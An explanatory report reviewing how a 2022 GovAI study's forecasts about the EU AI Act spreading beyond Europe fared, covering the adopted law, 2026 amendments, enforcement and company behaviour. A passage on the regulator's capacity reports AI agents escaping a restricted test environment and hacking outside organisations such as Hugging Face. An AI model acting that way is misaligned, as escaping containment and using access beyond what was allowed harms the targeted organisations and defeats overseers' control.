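# GovAI's 2022 report on the Brussels Effect and AI, and how its predictions fared

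## What the 2022 report asked and what it claimed

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in a 2012 paper and expanded the argument into a 2020 book, with cases including data protection, chemicals and toy safety. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Some EU policymakers hoped from the start that the Act would set a global standard.

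In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the EU's AI rules would spread beyond the EU. Charlotte Siegmann was then a predoctoral fellow in economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Markus Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Oxford research organisation that published the report in August 2022. They predicted that some companies would apply EU rules to products they sold outside the EU, and that some governments would write laws that borrowed from the EU's. They called both outcomes "likely", though only for parts of the EU regime, and described the conclusion as tentative.

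The report also used the term "Brussels Effect" more loosely than some other writers. It included any spread of EU rules, whether or not market forces caused it, and treated the effect as a matter of degree. This broader definition makes the effect easier to find, which matters when judging the forecast.

### The two effects and the GDPR precedent

A de facto effect occurs when companies voluntarily follow EU rules in places where the law does not require it. A company that faces a new EU rule can leave the EU market or stay. If it stays, it can sell one version of its product in the EU and another elsewhere, which Siegmann and Anderljung call differentiation. It can also sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere (non-differentiation). Only a company that stays and does not differentiate produces a de facto effect, and they traced that choice to five factors, including the size of the EU market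 and the cost of keeping two versions. A de jure effect occurs when other governments adopt rules partly because of the EU's rules.

Siegmann and Anderljung's main precedent was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018. Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel had already drawn the comparison in 2019, when both called for a GDPR for AI. As evidence of a de facto effect, Siegmann and Anderljung cited a finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, although the United States had no general privacy law. As evidence of a de jure effect, they counted six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, that had adopted similar rules.

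Neither figure proves that the GDPR was the cause. The website count comes from a 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis, and California had passed a privacy law resembling the GDPR the year before, so the GDPR may not be the only cause. Some scholars attribute the foreign laws instead to the Council of Europe, a separate and larger body whose data protection treaty dates from 1981. Siegmann and Anderljung had a decent reply, at least for the GDPR's predecessor, the Data Protection Directive of 1995. In a 2012 study, Graham Greenleaf checked 33 privacy laws outside Europe for ten elements that appeared in the Directive but not in the earlier international texts. Nineteen of the laws contained at least seven of these elements, which would be hard to explain without the EU's influence.

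The report was cautious about how much the GDPR tells us about AI rules. Data collection comes early in the making of a digital product, so a company that wants two data policies must split its product near the start, which is expensive. A chatbot label is added at the end and costs almost nothing to switch off by region. The GDPR also covers companies anywhere that handle the data of people in the EU. It gives foreign governments a direct reason to copy it, because the Commission can declare a country's protection adequate and let personal data flow there without further safeguards. Japan raised its standards and obtained such a decision. The draft AI Act had no equivalent to these adequacy decisions.

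Even the GDPR did not always protect users outside Europe. When WhatsApp imposed a new privacy policy in January 2021, it applied some of the most criticised parts only to those users. The GDPR shows that EU digital rules can spread widely, but it is weak evidence that the AI Act will spread as far.

### The draft law and the reason for studying it

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems into four risk levels. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, real-time biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk systems, which included hiring software and medical devices, would need a conformity assessment before sale in the EU. This assessment would check that the system met requirements in areas such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, the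 main duty would be to tell people they were dealing with AI. All other systems were classed as minimal risk and would carry no new duties.

Most of the burden fell on high-risk systems, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The Commission estimated that compliance would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17%. These costs give companies a reason to keep a cheaper, non-compliant version for other markets, if they can do so without building the product twice.

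Siegmann and Anderljung wanted to know what companies and governments would do because they were trying to work out how much good people concerned about the risks of advanced AI could do by working on EU policy. When they released the report, they argued that EU rules would affect how advanced AI turns out, at least where the rules applied, and that people outside government could help improve them. If the rules also spread beyond the EU, anyone who wants to shape AI's effect on the world would have reason to try to improve them. Siegmann and Anderljung already thought the first two claims were likely, but they were unsure whether the rules would spread, so they studied that. They conceded that the argument could still fail if other kinds of work did more good.

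Anderljung gave another reason in November 2022, at a public debate hosted by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. He said that EU policymakers kept citing global influence when they argued for the Act, and that the two authors had found no sustained study of the claim (*Transcript for the Policy Debate "The Brussels effect"*).

The authors published one number for their own confidence. They were about 75% confident that a stronger Brussels Effect would be desirable, which is a value judgement and not an estimate of how probable the effect was. They thought the spread of EU rules could counter the pressure on governments to compete through lax rules, and could give laboratories and countries a shared understanding of the risks. But a single regulatory model that spreads everywhere is harder to correct if it proves inadequate, and it leaves less room for other countries to try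 something better. The authors were more confident that improving the quality of EU rules was worthwhile, whether or not the rules spread.

### Why the forecasts are hard to grade

The authors gave no percentages or deadlines for diffusion itself. They used terms such as "likely", "plausible", "a decent chance" and "a modest chance". A reader can take "likely" to mean 55% or 90%, and an effect that has not appeared by a given year may still appear later. Even after the Act's adoption, the academic article *Brussels effect or experimentalism* treated the question as one observers had begun to speculate about, with much of the implementation still unfinished.

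Some of the predictions also concern provisions that later changed. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote mainly about the Commission's draft, which they expected to be negotiated for another one or two years. They mostly left aside the amendments under discussion in the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Other predictions were conditional. They thought an effect likely for some general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, which they mostly called foundation models), but this depended partly on whether the Act would cover such models, and the Commission's draft had no specific rules for them. By June 2023 the draft included some, as Siegmann and Anderljung noted in *The Brussels Effect and AI* (2023), a short summary of their work. There they still called the effect "likely", and added that other parts of the regulation would most likely not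 spread.

A more awkward difficulty is that the strength of a forecast depends on which page one opens. The executive summary of the 2022 report calls a de jure effect "likely" for parts of the regime. The chapter on foreign laws opens by calling it plausible for at least parts of the regime, "though it is far from certain". The duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes fares worse:

| Where the forecast appears | De facto effect from the disclosure duty |
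|---|---|
| Executive summary | "Modest chance" that companies also label content elsewhere |
| Introduction | Likely "only a very weak" effect |
| Summary table | "Likely for some", with strength depending on whether disclosure signals quality |
| Detailed discussion | Plausible if customers come to see disclosure as a sign of trustworthiness |

The table and the introduction can be more or less reconciled, because an effect can be likely to occur in some places and still be weak. But a reader could call the prediction correct either way, by quoting the table if chatbot labels spread and the introduction if they did not. The detailed discussions deserve the most weight because the authors give their reasons there. For chatbots, they reason that labels are cheap to add everywhere and equally cheap to confine to the EU, so the outcome depends on what customers want.

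The headline forecast is hard to get wrong. If both effects are "likely for parts" of the regime, one product line and one foreign statute would arguably be enough to confirm the forecast. The more specific predictions, about which products, requirements and countries, could more easily be wrong, so they are the better test.

The authors noted that a foreign law is evidence of a de jure effect only if the EU helped cause it. Resemblance to the AI Act is not enough, because two governments facing the same problem can choose the same remedy. They suggested checking who moved first and tracing how EU thinking reached foreign legislators. California had already passed a bot disclosure law in 2018, so they thought "California Effect" would be the more accurate name if chatbot disclosure rules spread through other countries' legislation.

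### Engler's rival forecast

The main competing forecast had appeared two months earlier. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Act would have wide influence but only a limited Brussels Effect. He used a narrower definition of the term, under which the EU must set worldwide rules unilaterally, through the pull of its market of 450 million consumers, so influence it shares with others does not count.

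Engler assessed the draft by type of system. He expected a clear effect on products already under safety regulation, such as medical devices and industrial machinery, because a manufacturer wants one production line. But foreign exporters, international standards bodies and other governments would help the EU write the detailed standards. For AI in services such as hiring and education, the outcome would depend on how the software was built. LinkedIn runs its algorithms on data from one interconnected network of users, which makes it hard to make a separate European version. A vendor that builds separate hiring models for separate clients can follow EU rules only for its European clients.

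Engler expected chatbot disclosure to become normal around the world, a bolder prediction than the GovAI report's, and a footnote in the report acknowledges the difference. Engler was nevertheless more sceptical about the Brussels Effect as a whole. Like the report, Engler's Brookings paper makes a stronger claim in its summary than in its later discussion. The summary predicts disclosure on most websites and apps, while the discussion allows that apps designed for particular countries may disclose only in Europe.

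In the November debate, Anderljung wondered aloud whether he and Engler agreed on everything and only summarised it differently. He had a point, since they gave similar accounts of medical devices and both thought Uber's case would depend on whether the company ran one algorithm across many markets or a different one in each. Engler added that the United States is the largest maker of medical technology and the EU is its biggest export market, so American firms partly meet EU standards and partly shape them. Engler said that whether this still counts as a Brussels Effect was "a definitional issue". A global device standard written with heavy American involvement could therefore confirm both GovAI's forecast and Engler's.

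Engler and Anderljung also agreed that the EU should take its time. Engler's paper had disputed the idea that being first would benefit European companies, since they benefit only if other countries follow. Anderljung was more optimistic but gave the same advice. No other major jurisdiction was close to passing anything comparable, so the EU had time to get the details right even if its aim was global influence.

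The sharpest disagreement in the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung debate was over the Council's proposal to bring general-purpose AI systems under the Act. Engler called the proposal "deeply confused" because it lacked a workable definition and abandoned the principle of regulating AI according to the risk of its use. Anderljung also doubted that "general purpose" was the right category, but he thought the Council was moving in the right direction. Many products would be built on a few underlying models, and the companies building those products would need information from the models' developers. The disagreement was about what the law should contain, but it also mattered for the forecast, because the duties in the final text would help determine whether developers had to change a model during training, where a separate European version is expensive, or could add a filter at the end.

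## How the law that was adopted differs from the draft the report studied

The EU finished the Act about when the 2022 report expected. According to the legislative history at European Sources Online, the negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) keeps the draft's basic structure but changes several of the provisions on which the report based its forecasts and adds a chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026, before most of the duties for high-risk systems had taken effect.

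### Bans, high-risk systems and fines

Siegmann and Anderljung found it unclear what the draft's ban on "subliminal techniques" covered. Read broadly, it might have reached the recommendation algorithms behind social media feeds, and they saw a small chance that companies would redesign those algorithms worldwide. Article 5(1)(a) of the adopted law keeps the phrase and adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whether or not that was the aim. The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, but it must be significant, and recital 29 protects common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising. It is still unclear from the text whether a recommendation algorithm could fall under the ban.

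Article 5 also bans several practices that the draft allowed. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, or infer people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on social scoring now covers private companies as well as public authorities.

The two authors expected little de facto effect from bans, because a ban removes a product from the EU and leaves no compliant version to sell elsewhere. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator falls under this ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, so the provider can keep the product on sale by adding safeguards.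 The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A company can confine a filter to Europe, but cleaner training data changes the model for everyone, so this ban could have a de facto effect.

The main change for high-risk systems is an exemption. Under the draft, a system intended for a listed use was automatically high-risk. Article 6(3) of the adopted law exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and must document that decision and register the system. A system that profiles people always remains high-risk, so the exemption does not cover software that ranks job applicants by their personal qualities. The list of high-risk uses also grew, and now includes pricing life and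 health insurance and trying to influence how people vote.

Siegmann and Anderljung correctly predicted that lawmakers would soften the draft's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", which they called nearly impossible to meet. They expected this partly because the French presidency of the Council had already proposed a softer version. Article 10(3) now requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. The change makes it easier to sell a compliant product in the EU. It also gives companies less reason to rebuild their datasets, which was one way the Act might have forced early forking.

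The Act's territorial scope changed less. Article 2 covers any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, and foreign providers and deployers whose systems' output is used in the EU, much as the draft did. This scope makes de facto effects harder to count, because an American company that complies when its system's output is used in the EU is obeying the law. Its compliance is voluntary only where no EU use is involved.

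The negotiations added rights for people harmed by AI. The draft gave them no right to complain to a regulator, and a footnote in the 2022 report cited a warning from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that authorities would struggle to find undisclosed deepfakes without such complaints. Article 85 of the final law lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them.

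The maximum fine rose only for prohibited practices, from 6% of global turnover to 7%, or €35 million if that is higher. For most other breaches it fell from 4% to 3%, and for giving regulators misleading information it fell from 2% to 1%. The largest drop was for breaking the data rules, from 6% to 3%, because the draft had the same maximum for those breaches as for prohibited practices.

### The new rules for general-purpose models

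Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) adds rules for general-purpose models, which the draft lacked. Article 53 gives every provider of such a model four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the regulator, to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and to publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two. The duty to inform companies that build on the model addresses the concern Anderljung raised in the November 2022 debate.

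Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users.

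Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same capability with less compute. The Commission can revise the threshold.

Under Article 55, providers in this tier must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and tampering. They can use a Code of Practice to show compliance.

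A de facto effect is more likely where compliance means changing the model itself, and the adopted duties only partly require that. A copyright policy affects which data a company collects before training, and under recital 106, the duty applies wherever the training takes place. A company that has tested a model for dangerous capabilities to comply with EU law has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. But Article 55 does not require the company to apply its safeguards in Brazil, so it could switch off some of them there, such as output filters.

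The draft would have left most enforcement to national authorities. Article 88 of the adopted law gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through a new AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

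The Omnibus extended the Office's authority to many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can also inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties. The draft Siegmann and Anderljung studied had no such central regulator, so the adopted Act is more of a threat to large AI developers.

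### The 2026 amendments and the current timetable

Under the original Act, most high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council amended the Act to postpone them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). As of early December 2026, the duties in the first four rows of this table apply.

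| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over those models; disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; machine-readable marking by content generators already on the market before August 2026 |
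| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

Lawmakers found it harder to agree on products than on dates. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that talks broke down at one point, mainly over machinery and medical devices. In the end, Parliament and the Council took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and left medical devices in. Machine makers will still face AI requirements, because the Commission must write corresponding ones into the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. Both the GovAI report and Engler had named machinery among the products most likely to show a de facto effect.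 If manufacturers adopt the new requirements worldwide, the forecast will have been right about EU influence but only loosely right about the AI Act, since the requirements will sit in the Machinery Regulation.

The duties for medical devices may also shrink before they apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act.

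Another clause gives companies a reason to delay compliance. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the duties start, it can keep selling that type and model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A manufacturer could launch a non-compliant device in 2027 and sell the same design everywhere for years, during which there would be no EU-compliant version to spread to other markets. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

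### The regulator's capacity

Siegmann and Anderljung listed the EU's "high regulatory capacity" among the reasons to expect a de facto effect. They meant the expertise to write workable rules, ideally before other governments do, and the ability to punish those who break them.

The lawmakers' explanation for the delay counts against the first part of this. Parliament and the Council wrote that late standards and late national preparations had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". In June 2026, the Commission was still consulting on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, 2026). It still listed them as drafts in late July, so a company trying to meet the original August deadline would have been working without final guidelines.

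The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In September, the Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) described an open letter from eight think tanks asking for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. AI Founders expected complaints to drive enforcement until then. A panel of 60 outside experts supports the Office. The Omnibus requires that the Office receive adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

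The first serious test of the Act came in July 2026, before the powers to enforce it took effect, when AI agents from the American developer OpenAI escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and its rival Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covered such cases. Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches another company's servers is acting in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial, and an escape is not planned.

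Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) paired this remark with a *New York Times* article that described the Act as a blueprint turned cautionary tale. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), officials call "technical compliance dialogues" with developers their "first tool of choice" and reserve formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The Commission also said, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating and funding their national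 authorities.

The Office has since gone a little further, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. The signatories of an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urged the Commission to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Dialogue is a reasonable way for a small office to start, but a company that expects no penalty has less reason to build a compliant product for Europe, let alone elsewhere.

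The EU has a better claim to first-mover advantage, at least formally. The European Commission calls the law the "first-ever legal framework on AI" on its *AI Act* page, though the 2022 report noted that China was already regulating recommendation algorithms. Still, Smuha observed in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulatory initiatives elsewhere consisted of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Siegmann and Anderljung had distinguished between governments that copy EU rules because they trust them and governments that wait to see results. Those that wait will learn little about the main high-risk duties before December 2027.

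### Liability

The GovAI report contains no forecast of a de facto effect for liability, because the Commission had not yet published its proposals. The Commission published them in September 2022, a month after the report. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing over harm caused by AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

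The other proposal became law in 2024 as a revised Product Liability Directive. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defect even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. It does not cover discrimination on its own, so a job applicant rejected by biased software cannot claim compensation under it. Voss has complained that the Commission neglected AI liability, and other members of the Parliament want to add liability provisions to fill gaps in the Act.

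According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the earlier 1985 Product Liability Directive inspired laws in more than a dozen countries but led to little litigation inside the EU.

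## Whether companies applied EU rules outside the EU

Siegmann and Anderljung assumed that companies would apply EU rules outside the EU only if this was profitable. They modelled companies as deciding first whether to stay in the EU and then whether to offer different products elsewhere, though they acknowledged that real companies make both decisions at once.

### The five factors

The first factor in the model is the size of the EU market. A large market gives companies a reason to stay in the EU, and the larger it is relative to the rest of the world, the less they gain from making a separate version for other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market. They used three rough proxies: the EU's share of world GDP (15%), Europe's share of AI spending (about 20%) and the EU's share of the software market (about 22%). Elsewhere in the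 chapter they give a range of 5 to 20% of AI spending, so the 15% minimum is uncertain.

EU rules also spread only if the market contains multinational companies. EU chemicals rules spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, while EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell regionally. It helps if a few large companies dominate, since they can all adopt the same policy without putting any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

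The second factor is stringency. EU rules must be stricter than other countries' rules on at least one point, or companies have nothing extra to adopt. The third factor is regulatory capacity, because companies are more likely to follow rules that are workable and enforced.

Fourth, demand and supply must be fairly inelastic, meaning that buyers and sellers react little to a higher price or a change in quality. Buyers inside the EU cannot easily avoid the rules, because imports must comply too. Outside the EU, a compliant product competes with non-compliant ones that may be cheaper, so it sells well only if the price difference is small or customers see compliance as a sign of quality.

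The fifth factor is the cost of differentiation, which varies widely. When European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company that has to collect different data or train a second model pays much more. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking, because the product splits in two near the start of its development.

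### The profit comparison

A company that stays in the EU has to pay the fixed cost of meeting EU rules whatever it does elsewhere, so that cost drops out of the second decision. Selling the compliant version everywhere is the better choice if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

All the terms refer to business outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the compliant version, and V₁ is the part of its compliance cost that grows with sales, such as wages for people who oversee the system. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of making that version meet other countries' rules, and D is the duplication cost of maintaining two products. The comparison assumes that any product meeting EU rules also meets other countries' rules.

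Suppose a company sells a customer service chatbot, and V₂ and F are zero. The table uses invented figures to compare two EU requirements: a notice telling customers they are talking to AI, and a change to the data the company uses to train the model.

| Invented figures, € million a year outside the EU | Chatbot notice | Change to training data |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the compliant version (R₁) | 99.5 | 98 |
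| Variable compliance cost (V₁) | 0 | 1 |
| **Left side: one version everywhere** | **99.5** | **97** |
| Revenue from a separate version (R₂) | 100 | 100 |
| Duplication cost (D) | 0.1 | 8 |
| **Right side: two versions** | **99.9** | **92** |

The company shows the notice only in the EU, because checking customers' locations costs less than the sales it would lose by showing the notice everywhere. It sells the retrained model worldwide, because a second model would need its own training, testing and updates.

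Customers' reactions can reverse either result. If customers trust a chatbot more when they are told it is AI, R₁ might rise to 101, and the company would show the notice everywhere. If the new training data made the model so much worse that R₁ fell to 90, the company would keep two models despite the expense.

### The forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the products in the Commission's draft.

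| Product | De facto effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other goods under EU safety law | Likely | Makers tend to sell one design worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Many products depend on one model, which is expensive to retrain |
| Hiring and worker management software | Plausible | Controversy favours strict standards, but employers in different regions may need different models |
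| Legal technology and biometric identification | Possible, with less confidence | Customers may want the strictest standard available |
| Credit scoring | Unlikely | National rules already divide the market |
| Government uses, such as policing and border control | Unlikely | Governments prefer local suppliers |

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" also made forecasts for individual requirements. It predicted that risk management was likely to spread because most of the cost comes at the start. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Documentation costs little to share once written. Work on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity often improves the underlying model, which benefits customers everywhere.

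It was harder to predict whether companies would apply the training data rules outside the EU. Versions trained on different data have to be developed separately from an early stage, which favours a single version. But the draft law also said that data should suit the place where the system would operate, and Article 10(4) of the adopted law keeps that wording. If regulators took this to mean European data, companies would have to build separate models anyway. Human oversight was not on the report's list of requirements likely to be applied outside the EU. A possible reason, based on the report's model, is that a company may need more staff for every market it adds.

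### What companies disclose

The duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet observe whether companies extend them to other markets. Companies may still prepare early, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation has tried to measure this. According to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, the foundation examined 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. American companies were the largest national group among them, at 35%.

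The 47% represents a small number of companies. Only 13% of the companies in the sample had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. That is roughly 200 companies, of which fewer than 100, or about 3% of the sample, were based outside the EU. The Foundation described the effect as "not yet broad-based".

Hajdari opens the article by stating that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act does bind any that sell AI systems in the EU. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf distinguishes this legal reach beyond the EU's borders from other kinds of Brussels Effect. The study counts citations, so it cannot show which companies must comply and which choose to, or whether any changed a product.

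One of its other findings does fit the model. Companies that cited the Act tended to have an AI strategy and board-level oversight, which cost about the same however many customers a company serves. But only 12.4% of all the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, which costs more as use grows. This pattern also fits the simpler explanation that companies put off difficult work until the law requires it.

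The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* used the same study to argue that it was too soon to dismiss the effect. It also acknowledged that some American companies had responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services. This differentiation is a reason to wait for evidence about products before drawing strong conclusions from policy documents.

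### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so they offer a better test. In August 2024, *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and broadly comply with the Act even in the United States. The first part of the prediction has held up. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026).

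Nagrath instead argued that the Act burdens American companies so heavily that it could weaken them against Chinese rivals. The article was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that argues for lighter technology regulation. It doesn't estimate compliance costs and relies on the maximum fines, including a 7% ceiling that applies only to prohibited practices. Nagrath is right that the Act sets these ceilings as a share of worldwide turnover, which can make a fine far larger than a company's AI revenue. But the risk of a large fine could also encourage companies to sell one compliant version everywhere, because a separate non-compliant version might reach European users.

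The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions. Both companies still have to obey the Act, but must show compliance in other ways.

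xAI's objection matters for the forecast because copyright rules bear on training data, where early forking should make a de facto effect most likely. According to Hajdari, the Thomson Reuters Foundation attributed the alignment of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI with "elements" of the Code to their wish to keep access to the European market. That explains why they would comply in Europe, but signing the Code does not commit them to the same safeguards elsewhere.

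Some of the work of complying with EU rules carries over to other countries, since a company that fixes a fault by retraining the model fixes it for all users. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that, for high-risk systems, a company that found a fault through EU risk management might likewise have to fix it worldwide, because an American court could hold that the company knew about it. They noted that a company might separate its European product to avoid that risk.

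It is much harder to show that the Act caused developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for and respond to severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish such frameworks. Meta did so in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the Code. The EU may have made these promises harder to abandon, but some US state laws now require frameworks too.

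Model documentation has a similar history. Researchers proposed "model cards", short summaries of a model's uses and limits, in 2018, and OpenAI published a long safety document with GPT-4 in March 2023. The EU had more influence on the public summary of training content, which the Act requires. Anyone in the world can read such a summary, but a company that publishes one for a model it sells in Europe is obeying the law. Publishing summaries for models it does not offer there would be evidence of a de facto effect.

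### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels also began to spread before the EU required them. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House they would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated content. Google introduced an invisible watermark for images the following month, and OpenAI began attaching information about their origin to its images in early 2024. The EU's labelling requirements took effect only in August 2026, so they cannot be the only reason for these labels, though companies had known of the draft rules since 2021.

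The adopted law also requires companies that offer content generators to mark the output in a machine-detectable form, a requirement that was not in the Commission's draft. This mark may spread outside the EU more easily than a visible notice, because an image made in Brazil can appear in Germany the same day, so a company may find it simpler to mark everything. California's 2018 bot law could have provided an early test for chatbot notices, but Siegmann and Anderljung found no study of whether companies had extended the notices to other states.

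### Products that reached the EU late

The best-known delays had legal causes other than the AI Act. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Meta paused the launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts, and released a more limited version in March 2025. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. All these products reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so the Act can have played at most an indirect part in the delays.

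Surveys suggest that delays are common, but they don't separate the Act's effects from other causes either. An opinion piece by FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation that runs investment conferences, cited a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies. Nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply with regulation. The AI Act is not UK law, so these results must partly reflect other rules or the decisions of companies that treat Europe as one market.

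Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to launch elsewhere first, and they counted this against a de facto effect because it would shrink the EU market. A delay also temporarily differentiates the product, because for several months customers in other countries use a version that the company has not yet prepared for Europe. EU rules spread only if the company later gives those customers the changes it made for Europe.

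### The case against expecting a Brussels Effect

Ben Crum, a political scientist at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, doubted that companies would behave as the Brussels Effect predicts. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, published in *Internet Policy Review* in August 2025, Crum argued that AI differs from the internet platforms through which EU privacy rules spread abroad. A social network is hard to divide because its users want to reach each other, but a business can replace one AI model with another fairly easily. Software developers and car makers also adapt the model to their own customers. Crum therefore expected a fragmented market in which companies could easily sell different versions in different places.

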